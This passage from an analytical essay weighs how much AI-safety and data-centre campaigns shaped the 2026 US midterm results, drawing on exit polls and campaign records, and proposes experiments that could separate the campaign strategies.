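With 60 contested seats, six of the nine would probably have lost without any advertisements about AI, so the groups could claim credit for about three. The last column makes the record look more remarkable than it is, because campaigners prefer to target opponents who are already likely to lose. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing, all of them would lose about 39% of the time. The calculation is also approximate because two of the nine were running for the Senate, and a third, Laurie Buckhout, was challenging a sitting Democrat in North Carolina.

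A political network's win rate depends heavily on which races it chooses. According to White, the crypto industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its spokesman then advertised a success rate of about 92%.

The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, which makes it better evidence for Guardrails Alliance than the others. But one result could have many local causes.

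Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. Many Republicans who kept their seats may also be boosters, since Republicans in Congress score much higher than Democrats on support for data centres. If 85% of all Republicans in close races were boosters, about 13 of any 15 losers would be too, even if being a booster had no effect on who lost.

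Conservative spending was no more successful. Alliance for a Better Future, which some observers group with the industry and others with social conservatives, spent about $2 million, by White's figures, on four Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost.

Two Republicans whom the groups opposed had moved some way towards the critics of AI. Roger Marshall of Kansas had said he would support local halts to data centres, but Tomorrow Together still campaigned against him. Mike Rogers of Michigan had called for slower AI development, but Guardrails Alliance backed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted to ban superintelligence. The groups had good reasons to prefer the Democrats, but the strategy of punishing Republicans works only if changing their position on AI can protect them, and other Republicans may conclude that it won't.

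### What the exit polls found

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called the subject a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Gage gives the subject as "AI and data centers", while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives it as "AI data centers". The second wording refers to buildings, so someone worried about an electricity bill could have said yes without thinking about AI models. Neither wording mentions safety or loss of control.

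Polls that made people choose got much lower figures, so AI could matter to most voters and still decide very few votes. Reason cites an NBC poll from October in which 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that had driven people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

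CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This is a problem for Garrison's argument, which depends on demands about AI being important to voters as well as popular. A president can ignore a popular demand if his party won't lose votes over it.

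Others think AI did lose Republicans votes. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers suggest that ties to an unpopular industry hurt the party. Their August poll found that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Opposition among independents makes the theory plausible, but an August poll can't show that anyone changed their vote in November.

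Prices are a simpler explanation for the result. The economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026, according to exit polls described by CBS News (2026). In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026), who tracked the local votes on data centres, calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see.

Some evidence suggests that talking about data centres didn't help. Citing figures from Dave Vorland of the tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason argues that Democrats couldn't stand out on the issue because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too. Candidates who were already behind might also have been keener to try a new subject.

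Voters may be starting to favour Democrats on AI. In September neither party had a clear lead on the issue, but *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that an exit poll for Climate Power, a campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. That advantage may have little to do with data centres, because *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters preferred Democrats on almost everything except immigration. Nor does a lead on data centres show which party people trust to keep an AI model under control.

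### What evidence would separate the strategies

The election results fit all three strategies because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the AI campaigns. A campaign group could measure its effect by picking 40 similar districts, running advertisements about AI safety in 20 of them chosen at random, and comparing the results. If districts normally differ by about 4 percentage points for unrelated reasons, this test could reliably detect only effects of about 3.5 points or more. Surveys of voters in each district could detect smaller changes and show whether the advertisements turned Republicans against safety rules.

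A party-cue experiment like the one on oil drilling would test the fear about climate policy more directly. Researchers would tell some people that Democrats had proposed mandatory testing, tell others that both parties had, and not mention parties to the rest. If Republicans supported testing as much when Democrats sponsored it as when no party was named, Garrison would be right that partisan support does little harm. If their support fell sharply with Democratic sponsors but not with joint ones, it would be worth accepting weaker bills to seek support from both parties.

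Votes in the new Congress will provide evidence about how politicians respond. Punishing them works if Republicans who narrowly survived a campaign over AI become more willing to vote for safety rules than similar Republicans who faced none. To test the quiet approach, one could compare safety measures inside large, routine bills with similar measures that senators announce at press conferences. The comparison would have to account for uncontroversial measures being more likely to go into routine bills.

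The easiest way to test the fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did, would be to repeat an old poll. In June 2026, 64% of Republicans wanted the government to review the most advanced models before release. If the same pollster asked the same question after a year of Democratic campaigning on AI and the figure was still near 64%, the fear would look exaggerated. A fall to 45% would suggest that it was justified, especially if Democrats' support had held steady.
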